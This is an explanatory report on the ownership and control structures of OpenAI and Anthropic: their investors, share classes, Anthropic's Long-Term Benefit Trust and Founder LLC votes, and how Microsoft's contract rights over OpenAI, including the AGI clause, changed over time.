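# Legal and governance risks in the ownership structures of frontier AI companies

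## The companies, their investors and their legal forms

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the largest, and both have unusual ownership structures. Each has raised, or secured promises of, more than $100 billion from outside investors, and has said that a public purpose limits what those investors can demand. A charity controls OpenAI's business. Anthropic's charter states a public benefit, and a trust with no financial interest in the company has the power to elect most of its directors.

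The legal risk arises where investors' rights overlap with those of the charity or trust. Investors who have paid billions hold contracts and usually shares, while the charity or trust has a purpose and certain powers to defend it. If the two sides want different things, the outcome depends on what the documents say, who may go to court over them and which regulators have an interest. Understanding this risk requires knowing what kind of legal body each company is and why it needed so much outside money.

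### Why donations do not cover the cost

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and answering users' requests afterwards takes many more. According to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), a reconstruction of the company's finances from public reports, Anthropic pays xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, $1.25 billion a month for a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

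Donations are not large enough to fund a frontier AI company. OpenAI's founders pledged $1 billion in 2015, according to the magazine Outlook Business, a large sum for a research laboratory. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, OpenAI's whole founding pledge would last about three weeks.

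Current bills are only part of the explanation. Mint also reports that Anthropic still had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, or 80% of everything it had raised since its founding. With that much cash, it does not need investors to pay this year's bills, but it does need the means to back its commitments for later years. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts the company's non-cancellable hosting and computing commitments at $54.6 billion at the end of 2025, and its total long-term commitments at more than $417 billion by early 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) arrived at roughly $800 billion from a close reading of the October prospectus. The figures come from different dates and may not count the same contracts, so they cannot be used to calculate a growth rate, but the $417 billion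 and the $800 billion are each more than three times the cash.

At OpenAI the shortfall is more immediate. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, a guide for private investors, cites reporting that the company expects about $36 billion of revenue in 2026 and nearly $280 billion of negative free cash flow from 2026 to 2030. Negative free cash flow is the amount by which spending, including on equipment, exceeds the cash the business brings in, and it has to be funded from other sources.

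Three investors committed about 90% of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in its March 2026 round. Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank committed $30 billion each. Amazon rents out computing capacity and Nvidia designs chips, so both are strategic investors, meaning investors that also supply, buy from or compete with the company they fund.

A supplier has a reason to invest that a pension fund lacks, because part of the money comes back as orders. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones. According to Smalera, Anthropic promised in the same agreement to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, which is over four times the maximum new investment. Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic's products. Reuters found that 47% of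 Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through their cloud marketplaces, and calculated that the platforms kept about 16 cents of each dollar. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes selling through these marketplaces as a way to reach customers quickly, but concedes that the same relationships could create conflicts of interest.

Suppliers provide only part of the capital. Four investment firms (Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia) led Anthropic's $65 billion round of May 2026, which included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised. Anthropic (2026) announced at the closing of its November 2026 public offering that seven technology companies had bought about $26.0 billion of stock alongside it, a little over a fifth of the $119.5 billion total. Anthropic's latest money therefore came from a much wider group than OpenAI's did, but this does not reduce its dependence on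 the same few companies for chips and distribution.

### Shares, votes and duties

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It gives its holder a claim on part of what remains after the company has paid its debts. A vote is a right to take part in the decisions that the law or the company's charter reserves for shareholders. The most important of these is usually the election of directors. In most companies each share carries one vote, but a share can carry no votes or many. Amazon owns about a seventh of Anthropic and has no votes, while Founder LLC gets 50.1% of the voting power from a single share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

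The board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves major transactions. Each director owes the organisation a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to act carefully and loyally on its behalf, even if an investor nominated that director. The organisation's legal form determines what loyalty requires, and four forms matter here.

A nonprofit has no owners and may not distribute its surplus to the people who run or fund it. It can accept gifts and borrow, but it has no shares to sell, so it cannot offer investors a stake in its growth. If it is a charity, its directors owe their loyalty to the charitable purpose. A charity may own or control a profit-making company, which makes it a nonprofit parent, but it must use that control for its charitable purpose.

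In 2019 OpenAI adopted a hybrid form called the capped-profit company, in which investors can receive at most a fixed multiple of what they put in and anything above that goes to the charity. OpenAI's multiple was 100, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that holding had produced $1.5 billion, the charity would have received the remaining $500 million. If it had produced $400 million, the investor would have kept all of it, forty times the stake, and the charity would have received nothing from the cap.

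Investors seldom reach a cap of 100 times their original investment. Doing so within ten years takes a return of about 58% a year, and until they reach the cap, they are in the same position as ordinary shareholders. The charity in effect held a claim on extreme success, which reasonable people could value very differently depending on how likely they thought that success was. The cap also rises with the amount invested, so a 100-times cap on a $122 billion round would be $12.2 trillion.

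A cap on returns limits how much money investors can take out, but it does not change their votes or the vetoes in their contracts. Outlook Business confuses money with control when it writes that OpenAI capped returns so that investors would not have too much say. Any restraint on investors' influence at OpenAI after 2019 came from the nonprofit's position as parent.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' returns. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Press accounts tend to omit the second of these. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), for instance, describes a balance between shareholders and the company's stated mission. Axios also considers Anthropic's PBC status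 more significant than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, an odd comparison because OpenAI's business is now also a PBC, with the foundation above it. Directors of both companies are required to weigh all three interests, so a board that does this honestly and then favours the shareholders has probably complied.

The last form is the purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. In a purpose trust, trustees hold property to advance a stated aim, and no individual has a beneficiary's claim to it, which leaves open who will make sure the trustees pursue that aim. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. Smalera counted five members in June 2026, none with a financial stake in the company. The trust holds one special share, whose only value is the power to elect directors.

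### How the two companies reached their present forms

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a profit-making arm controlled by the nonprofit, and capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Microsoft became its main partner that year and received extensive rights over OpenAI's work in exchange for costly cloud computing.

OpenAI changed its legal form for the second time in October 2025. Fortune reported that it had completed a recapitalization, a change in a company's classes of ownership and in who holds them. The profit-making arm became OpenAI Group PBC and no longer capped investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, and Microsoft held a stake of about 27% after the change, then worth around $135 billion. The attorneys general of Delaware and California let the plan proceed, and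 California's did so after winning concessions.

SmartAsset dates OpenAI's $122 billion funding round to March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. Outlook Business reports that the round was complete by April. On 8 June, OpenAI disclosed that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares to the public (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, Associated Press). It added that it might wait, because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company.

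Anthropic's structure has changed less than OpenAI's. It has been a public benefit corporation (PBC) since 2021 and added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It has never had a nonprofit parent or a profit cap, so no charity has the kind of prior claim on its assets that complicated OpenAI's restructuring. Its valuation rose from $183 billion in its Series F round to $380 billion in February 2026, when it raised $30 billion, and to $965 billion in May, when it raised $65 billion. It publicly filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Its shares, offered at $83 each, began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

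### Who holds what

Ownership percentages for these companies are of little use without dates because they change, as Google's share of Anthropic shows. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a share of roughly 14%, citing court documents, and noted a contractual ceiling of 15%. Just before the IPO, the share was about 12.6%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, and the shares Google then bought were to raise it to 13.7%.

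| Company | Holder | Holding | Date of the figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | about 27% | October 2025, before the $122 billion round | Fortune |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | about 26% | October 2025, before the $122 billion round | Outlook Business |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $50 billion committed, no percentage given | March 2026 round | Outlook Business |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | $30 billion committed, no percentage given | March 2026 round | Outlook Business |
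| OpenAI | SoftBank | $30 billion committed in this round, no percentage given | March 2026 round | Outlook Business |
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.7%, without votes | 17 November 2026, projected for after the IPO | Asianet Newsable |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.7%, without votes | 17 November 2026, projected for after the IPO | Asianet Newsable |
| Anthropic | Seven founders | about 3.2% each of the voting Class A shares | November 2026, projected for after the IPO | Financial Express |
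| Anthropic | Nvidia | $10 billion committed, no percentage given | late 2025 | Fortune |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | $5 billion committed, no percentage given | late 2025 | Fortune |

The OpenAI percentages are out of date. Neither SmartAsset nor Outlook Business gives a breakdown of holders after the March round, and OpenAI's draft prospectus would probably include one, but OpenAI filed it confidentially. As a rough estimate, if the whole $122 billion bought new shares at the $852 billion valuation, the buyers received about 14.3% of the company, and every earlier holding shrank by that proportion. Microsoft's stake would have fallen from 27% to about 23%, and the Foundation's from 26% to about 22%. This assumes that neither of them bought more shares and that OpenAI issued no others, and either assumption may be false. Outlook Business wrote after the round that the Foundation "still holds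 roughly 26%", but unless the Foundation received additional shares, that is probably the October figure repeated.

The percentages for Anthropic are recent but slightly high. They come from an amended filing of 17 November, when the company planned to issue 801.3 million new shares in the IPO. It actually issued 1,103 million, including those the underwriting banks had an option to buy. Other things equal, the larger issue lowers Amazon's and Google's holdings by about 0.3 percentage points each.

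Amazon's 14.7% stake also understates its financial interest, because much of its investment is in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* calculates that full conversion would bring Amazon to about 23.8%, so an assessor who counted only issued shares would miss more than a third of the position. Amazon chose to keep a cap on its ownership, so the remaining notes stay as debt for now.

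Anthropic's smaller investors are harder to trace because the company did not have to name those who held less than 5% and were selling no shares in the offering. Public information about them comes from the press, which has reported that the investment firm ICONIQ Capital holds a stake worth about $17 billion and that GIC, one of Singapore's state funds, has invested more than $4.5 billion. These figures give a sense of scale, but a legal analysis should not treat them as established holdings.

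### The order of the questions

Once the legal forms and the holders are identified, an assessment can work through the following questions. Their order matters because an early mistake about control makes most of the later answers unreliable.

1. Who controls the company? This means finding out who elects and removes the directors, and who can block a decision without electing anyone.
2. What have the investor and cloud contracts already given away, including any compute commitment that the company must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity?
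3. Does a charity have a claim on the company's assets, and who has standing, the legal right to bring that claim to court?
4. If a charity-controlled company has restructured, what did the regulators examine, and which of their conditions can somebody enforce?
5. Does a strategic investor's stake give it influence over a competitor, or information about one, that would concern a competition authority?
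6. Who can dismiss the chief executive, and what must directors do when their own interests conflict with the company's?
7. How did comparable disputes at Uber, WeWork and Alibaba end, and are the facts close enough for the comparison to help?
8. What changes for the mission once members of the public own shares?
9. Which of the answers rest on a court's findings, and which only on a settlement or on one party's allegations?

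## Working out who controls a lab

Counting shares is a poor way to find out who controls Anthropic, because the two holders with the most power, Founder LLC and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, own one special share each. An assessor therefore has to take every control right, meaning any power to decide or block what the company does, and trace it to whoever holds it. Five steps are enough for most companies:

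1. List the share classes. For each one, record who holds it, whether it carries a claim on profits, a vote or both, and what happens to it on a sale.
2. Count the votes on ordinary matters, the ones that go to shareholders generally.
3. Go through the board seat by seat and record who elects the director, who can remove the director and who fills a vacancy.
4. Look for vetoes and rights to advance notice. These may be in the charter, in agreements among shareholders or in commercial contracts, including those behind a compute commitment.
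5. For each of these arrangements, find out who can amend or abolish it, and by what majority.

Press accounts often report only the voting percentages, which are easy to find. The amendment rules are harder to find and can matter more, because a power is weak if somebody else can easily cancel it. Control of the board is easy to trace at OpenAI, where the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business, but Anthropic's structure has more parts.

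### Share classes and ordinary votes

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. The table combines what Financial Express and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported about its filings.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Vote on ordinary matters | Special terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, 49.9% of the total between them | None |
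| F | Founder LLC, one share | No | 50.1% of the total | The vote stays at 50.1% however many Class A shares exist |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust, one share | No | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| N | Mainly strategic investors | Yes | None, except where the law requires one | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unrelated buyer |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | None | Votes on a few special matters |

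Strategic investors such as Amazon cannot vote their Class N shares, but if Amazon sold its stock to an unrelated buyer, the buyer would generally receive Class A shares and could vote them. Mowshowitz adds that the Public Benefit Fund, a charitable vehicle to which Anthropic plans to give 5% of its stock, will also hold Class N shares and so will not vote.

Class E is the most unusual of the five classes because, by Mowshowitz's account, an employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Class E votes do not count in ordinary business, but they matter when someone wants to overrule the trust.

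Ordinary matters include shareholder proposals and the election of every director whom the trust does not choose. Class A holders have 49.9% of the general vote on these matters, split in proportion to their holdings, so someone with 10% of Class A has 4.99% of the general vote. At the offer price of $83 a share, 10% of Class A would cost roughly $65 billion.

The buyers in the public offering have little more influence as a group. Anthropic offered 980 million shares, some on behalf of existing holders, and gave the underwriters an option on 147 million more. Together these shares are about 14% of Class A and carry 7% of the general vote. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that they could not change the outcome of a shareholder vote or a director election "regardless of how they vote."

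Together, the founders can cast more than 50.1% of the general vote because they also own Class A shares. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 245 million of these shares for each founder. The total of about 1.7 billion is roughly 22% of the class and adds 11 percentage points, so if the seven founders agree, they can cast about 61% of the general vote. Their economic stake is about 13% of the stock outstanding. These estimates are probably a little high, because the listed holdings include some options and unvested shares and, in Dario Amodei's case, shares that he votes by proxy.

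Each member of Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides for the whole share. Four of the seven founders can therefore direct all 50.1% of the votes, and can pass a proposal even if the other three founders and every other shareholder oppose it.

This arrangement gives the chief executive less power than founders usually get from special shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report, contrasts it with SpaceX, where the listing concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands. Dario Amodei has one vote in seven, so even with his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, he needs two more founders for a majority. Only continuing founders vote, so if two left, three of the remaining five could direct the share.

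Anthropic's founders can sell stock without losing control of the company. Anthropic disclosed that their voting rights do not depend on their economic stake and that new share issues will not dilute those rights, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which summarises a CNBC report. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. Donating that 80% would cut their economic stake from about 13% to under 3%, but Founder LLC would still have 50.1% of the general vote.

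The Class F share ends when enough founders have left, and no published account gives it a fixed expiry date. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, also from Reuters, describes the trigger as the departure of most of the co-founders. Readers need the exact number from the charter, because it determines how few people could direct a majority of the vote just before the share lapses. After that, Class A holders would have the whole general vote, and the 10% holder's vote would rise from 4.99% to 10%.

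Even then, shareholders could not replace the board quickly. Under Anthropic's filing, the directors will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. Companies once used such staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since given them up.

### Who elects and removes the directors

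When Anthropic listed, the trust could elect four of its seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Founder LLC's majority decides who fills the other three seats. No outside investor can elect a director without the help of the trust or Founder LLC.

Investors previously had a little more say in choosing the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), analyses the company's charter as of 7 October, shortly before the prospectus became public. At that time, holders of voting preferred stock, the class that venture investors usually buy, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the trust had the remaining four seats. Under the class rights in the prospectus, investors no longer have a separate seat.

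The trust gained its four seats gradually. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported that in December 2023, the trust's first year, it elected one of five directors and was due to elect three of five once its powers phased in. The board later grew to seven. Kingston, a professor of business ethics who has followed the trust, dates its first majority to 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and said that directors appointed by the trust now outnumbered the rest.

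That majority lasted 38 days, until Jay Kreps, whom the trust had appointed, resigned on 22 May and left three directors on each side. Under the charter that loops describes, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks a tied board vote as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest. He would therefore have decided any vote that split the trust's choices from the other directors. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but it was still empty on 7 October.

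Outsiders also had trouble telling which directors the trust had chosen. When Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined the board in February, Anthropic did not announce who had appointed him. Kingston first counted him as the trust's choice, but later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei instead. A writer called loops inferred by elimination that the trust had chosen Liddell. An assessor should use the charter and the filings to establish who appointed each director, because a mistake about one can change who appears to have chosen the majority.

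The trust's power to elect four directors does not let it give them orders. They owe the same fiduciary duties as the other three directors and may disagree with the trustees. The trust's leverage over them is its power to remove them. Under Delaware's general rule, only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause, so Founder LLC cannot use its 50.1% to remove the trust's directors without cause.

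Delaware law also lets each side block the largest decisions. A merger or charter change ordinarily needs a board resolution and then a shareholder vote. Four directors from the trust could stop a sale of the company at the board, and four founders could stop it at the shareholder vote, so neither group can sell Anthropic alone. This mutual block is probably the most important practical result of the structure, and readers can't infer it from the 50.1% figure alone.

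Because a single holder, the trust, elects most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a controlled company and exempts it from some governance rules, including the one that keeps executives off the committee that nominates directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. Its audit and compensation committees have only independent directors. Narasimhan and Liddell sit on a separate committee for safety and risk.

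### The trustees and what they can stop

Four people held the trust's powers in late October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, names them as the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security; former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and Stubbs. The trust should have five members, but the fifth seat had been open since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

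Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This keeps investors and founders from choosing them, at least formally, and also lets a small group renew itself without any outside vote. The agreement governing the trustees may contain further rules on selection, but Anthropic had not published it as of 7 October.

The trustees get information in two main ways. They advise Anthropic's leadership on major decisions, particularly about the risks of AI and its effects on society. The charter that loops analysed also gives the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or of a majority of the company's shares. Notice is useful because the trustees could do little about a transfer they learned of afterwards. But to stop one, they would have to persuade or replace their directors, which may take longer than the notice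 period.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says Anthropic's trust can block important decisions under terms the company has not disclosed. NDTV Profit, working from the registration statement, found only the power to elect and remove directors, and no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Both accounts could be right. A board majority can block most decisions, so Bilanz may be referring to what the trust's directors can do, or the trust may have an additional veto in an unpublished contract. Until someone produces such a contract, an assessor should count only the trust's power over directors.

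A voting agreement, a contract in which shareholders promise to vote in certain ways, could change the count. According to loops, the charter implies that the trust is a party to one. If the trust has promised to elect particular people, or people whom someone else proposes, its four seats give it less control than they appear to. Companies normally file important agreements as exhibits to a prospectus, so an assessor should check the exhibits for both the voting agreement and the trust agreement.

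The trust also needs someone to hold it to its purpose, since no individual can enforce it as a beneficiary. According to published descriptions, the trust agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. This right is separate from shareholders' right to sue the directors of a PBC. Those who can enforce the trust are largely the people it is supposed to restrain. They could complain if the trustees broke the rules, but they would have little reason to complain if the trustees were merely passive.

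### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's trust has never had final authority over the company, but who holds that authority has changed. According to a paper Fortune reported on in June 2026, Anthropic's governance model is better than OpenAI's, but a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Before the company's listing, the required supermajority was reported to be 85%.

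Anthropic's charter of early October contained no power to dissolve the trust without its consent. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. The writer known as loops inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, and expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the listing.

Mowshowitz, who read the full prospectus at the end of October, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. His summary is a better guide to the current rule than loops's analysis, which used a charter that predates the founders' special votes. But it is only one commentator's summary, and the share of votes needed to overrule the trust still has to be confirmed. Financial Express and NDTV Profit both describe the rights of all five classes, but neither gives a percentage. The 85%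 figure should not be assumed to apply, because it was for a different group of voters.

The founders' control depends heavily on which shares count toward the threshold. Suppose the threshold were 85% of the general vote. The Class F share would supply 50.1 points, and the remaining 34.9 would have to come from Class A, which would take 70% of the Class A shares. The founders own about 22% of Class A, so they would still need a little over 60% of everyone else's Class A shares, and outside investors could easily refuse. If only Class A counted toward the same 85%, the founders would need about 81% of everyone else's shares. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the founders' votes and the employees' Class E votes are enough on their own, in which case outside investors have no part in the decision.

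"Overrule" could also mean abolishing the Class T share, rewriting the trust agreement or reversing one choice of director. Abolition would be public and hard to explain to anyone who had taken the mission seriously. A power to reverse single decisions would be easier to use and would weaken the trust more in everyday business. An assessor should therefore check the trust agreement and the charter, as amended for the listing, to find out which acts the override covers, which classes vote on it, what majority each class must reach, and whether the trust has to consent.

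The company would keep its public benefit purpose even if the trust were removed. According to The Standard, the filing requires directors to follow the provisions on that purpose even if the Class T share passes to someone not bound by the mission. Directors would still have a duty to balance, but four of the seven seats would no longer belong to people with a reason to insist on it.

In Mowshowitz's reading, the override is also temporary. Class E lapses together with Class F, so the trust would be strongest after most of the founders had left, and he expects it to run Anthropic from then on. But he expects this to happen well after the period in which Anthropic itself anticipates runaway AI progress. If he is right, the trust will become fully independent too late for the decisions it was set up to influence.

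### Whether the trust is a real check

Anthropic's founders designed its structure after working at OpenAI. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, and a pressure campaign brought him back five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that later that month Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. His assurance might mean that Anthropic's trust is sturdier than OpenAI's nonprofit board was, or that the trust cannot do anything as drastic as dismissing a chief executive.

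The case that the trust is a real check is strongest for outside investors. Critics of the earlier arrangement worried that an investor could buy enough shares to reach the supermajority needed to abolish the trust, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell at a gain. That would no longer work, because Amazon and Google have no general votes and a buyer of every Class A share on the market would still be outvoted by Founder LLC. The trustees have no financial stake that an investor could appeal to, and investors have no vote on their successors.

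The argument that the trust can check the founders rests on how hard it would be for them to overrule it. They cannot remove its directors by an ordinary vote. According to Mowshowitz, they would need help from the employees, many of whom joined because of the company's stated mission and might refuse. Similarly, a veto gives a president influence even though Congress can override it. If the founders could defeat the trust only by campaigning openly among their own staff, the trust might often get its way without a vote.

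The opposing case is that those employees work for the founders, and most of them own stock or expect to. At OpenAI in 2023, staff with valuable equity were among those who pressed for the chief executive's return, even though the board had the legal power to dismiss him. Anthropic's design reduces this problem by giving Class E votes in proportion to charitable pledges, so the employees who have pledged the most shares have the most votes. But they may still want those shares to be worth as much as possible, and the pledge does not make them independent of their boss.

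Trustees who expect to lose a confrontation may also avoid starting one. The founders would then never need the override, so the lack of any recorded use would prove nothing. This is the best argument for the sceptical reading because it explains why outsiders cannot tell a weak trust from one on good terms with the founders.

The trust's choice of members raises a different concern. Kingston noted over the summer that its two specialists in AI safety had left without comparable replacements. The remaining trustees knew about foreign policy, economics and global health, which matter to Anthropic's mission. Kingston thought concern about losing control of an advanced system was less well represented, although he pointed out that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Stubbs, who joined later, is an astrophysicist.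 Based on the prospectus, Mowshowitz similarly regards the trust as a good governance body rather than a safety body. Trustees without safety expertise can still choose capable directors, but they depend more on management to tell them when something is dangerous.

Cuéllar's move supports the same conclusion, though it is only one case. A trustee who might later take a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Nothing public suggests that this incentive affected any of his decisions. A rule requiring trustees to wait a year or two before accepting such a job would remove the doubt.

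On present evidence, the trust is a strong check on outside investors, but its ability to check the founders is untested. This difference is easy to miss because Anthropic describes the trust as protecting its mission from commercial pressure in general, which founders can feel too. Anthropic has told investors that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and the individual founders may all differ from those of other shareholders, but it has said less about what happens when the trust's interests differ from the founders'.

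The trust's conduct could settle whether it controls the lab. Appointments that management welcomes reveal little, since a strong trust and a weak one would both make them. It would be strong evidence of control if the trust elected a director whom the founders had opposed, or declined to re-elect one who had sided with management against a serious safety objection. The clearest evidence would be if the trust's directors outvoted the founders on the board to make a costly decision, such as delaying a model release, and the founders accepted the result without appealing to employees for support.

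The sceptical reading would gain support if Anthropic changed the trust's rules soon after a disagreement, if more trustees took jobs at the company, or if trustees resigned without giving reasons. Vacancies are another sign, and the easiest to follow. The trust alone can fill its four seats, and it left one empty from May until at least October, while the chief executive held the tie-breaking vote. A single long vacancy proves little, because a good candidate can take months to find, but a second one in a year when the board faced a contested safety decision would be much harder to excuse.

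## Reading the investor and cloud contracts

An investor that does not control a company's board can still restrict the company through contracts, which remain binding when the directors change. The OpenAI Foundation, not Microsoft, chooses OpenAI's directors, but until April 2026 OpenAI could not sell its models freely through Amazon's cloud because it had promised Microsoft exclusivity.

Most of this dependence comes from six kinds of contract term:

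| Term | What to look for | What usually happens if the company falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusive licence | Which models it covers, whether it includes unreleased research, when it ends | The investor seeks damages, or a court order against the competing sale |
| First refusal on cloud work | How long the investor has to respond, whether it must match a rival's price | The investor claims its lost profit or tries to block the rival's contract |
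| Revenue share | Which revenue counts, the rate, any cap, any right to audit | The company owes the unpaid share, often with interest |
| Staged funding | Who decides whether the company has met a milestone, what lets the investor withdraw | The investor keeps the next instalment |
| Conversion deadline | The date by which the company must change its legal form, whether a regulator's delay extends it | The investment shrinks, turns into debt or falls due for repayment |
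| Purchase commitment | The minimum, whether unused capacity carries over, the grounds for cancelling | The company pays for what it did not use |

Missing a condition can hurt a company more than breaking a promise. A company that breaks a promise owes damages, which it can dispute in court for years. But if it misses the condition for its next instalment of funding, the investor can decline to pay, and the company has no grounds to sue.

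Conversion deadlines matter most where a charity controls the company. Suppose an investor puts in $10 billion and can demand it back unless the company becomes an ordinary corporation within two years. The charity's directors can still vote against the conversion. But if the company has already spent the money on chips, rejecting the conversion could bankrupt the company, which gives the investor a lot of power over the decision even without a vote.

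These contracts can also create legal risks for the investor. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust. An exclusive deal can also restrain competition, even when both sides honour it.

### How Microsoft's rights over OpenAI changed

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This suited OpenAI's charitable purpose, since it would keep the most powerful systems out of one investor's hands. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026)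 traces the wording on AGI from the 2019 investment announcement onwards.

Microsoft (2025) described its main rights in January of that year. It could use OpenAI's models in its own products, and the two companies shared revenue. OpenAI's application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to its models, ran only on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. These terms were to last until 2030. Microsoft also had the right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing work. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* gives this as one likely reason that Amazon and OpenAI did not reach a deal sooner.

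Microsoft, a minority investor, used its contracts to bargain over OpenAI's legal form when the companies rewrote the agreement in October 2025, alongside OpenAI's recapitalization. Fortune reported that the new terms lifted a 2019 restriction on raising capital. Microsoft supported the recapitalization and gave up its right of first refusal. OpenAI (2025) announced that, in return, it had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services and extended Microsoft's rights to its models and products through 2032, including any models built after AGI.

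Under the October terms, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI's board alone could declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The definition of research included confidential methods and models meant only for internal use, but not model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Microsoft kept its rights to the weights.

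In February 2026, on the day OpenAI announced its deal with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement that the terms between them had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They confirmed that Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, that the definition of AGI was the same, and that Microsoft's revenue share covered OpenAI's sales through other cloud providers.

The terms changed two months later, when Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud and that Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive.

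| Version | Microsoft's licence | Exclusivity | Revenue share | End date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original clause, as the terms stood in January 2025 | Models and infrastructure, for use in its products | OpenAI's API only on Azure | Both companies pay | 2030, with Microsoft's rights ending earlier on AGI |
| October 2025 | Exclusive until AGI, and rights to models and products continue after it | API products only on Azure until AGI, other products on any cloud | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | 2032 for models and products; verified AGI or 2030 for research |
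| February 2026 | Unchanged | "Stateless" APIs only on Azure | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| April 2026 | Models and products, not exclusive | None, but products ship first on Azure | Only OpenAI pays, up to a total cap | 2032 for the licence, 2030 for the payments |

Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. They are probably right, but Microsoft applied the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" only to the revenue payments. It did not mention the expert panel or the research licence, which had been due to end once AGI was verified. An assessor should read the amended agreement before assuming that no rights still depend on AGI.

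### Why the AGI clause invited a lawsuit

The charter's definition of AGI does not specify which humans a system has to outperform, how much work counts as "most", or whether a system that needs occasional help is autonomous. Two honest experts could therefore disagree by years about when AGI was achieved.

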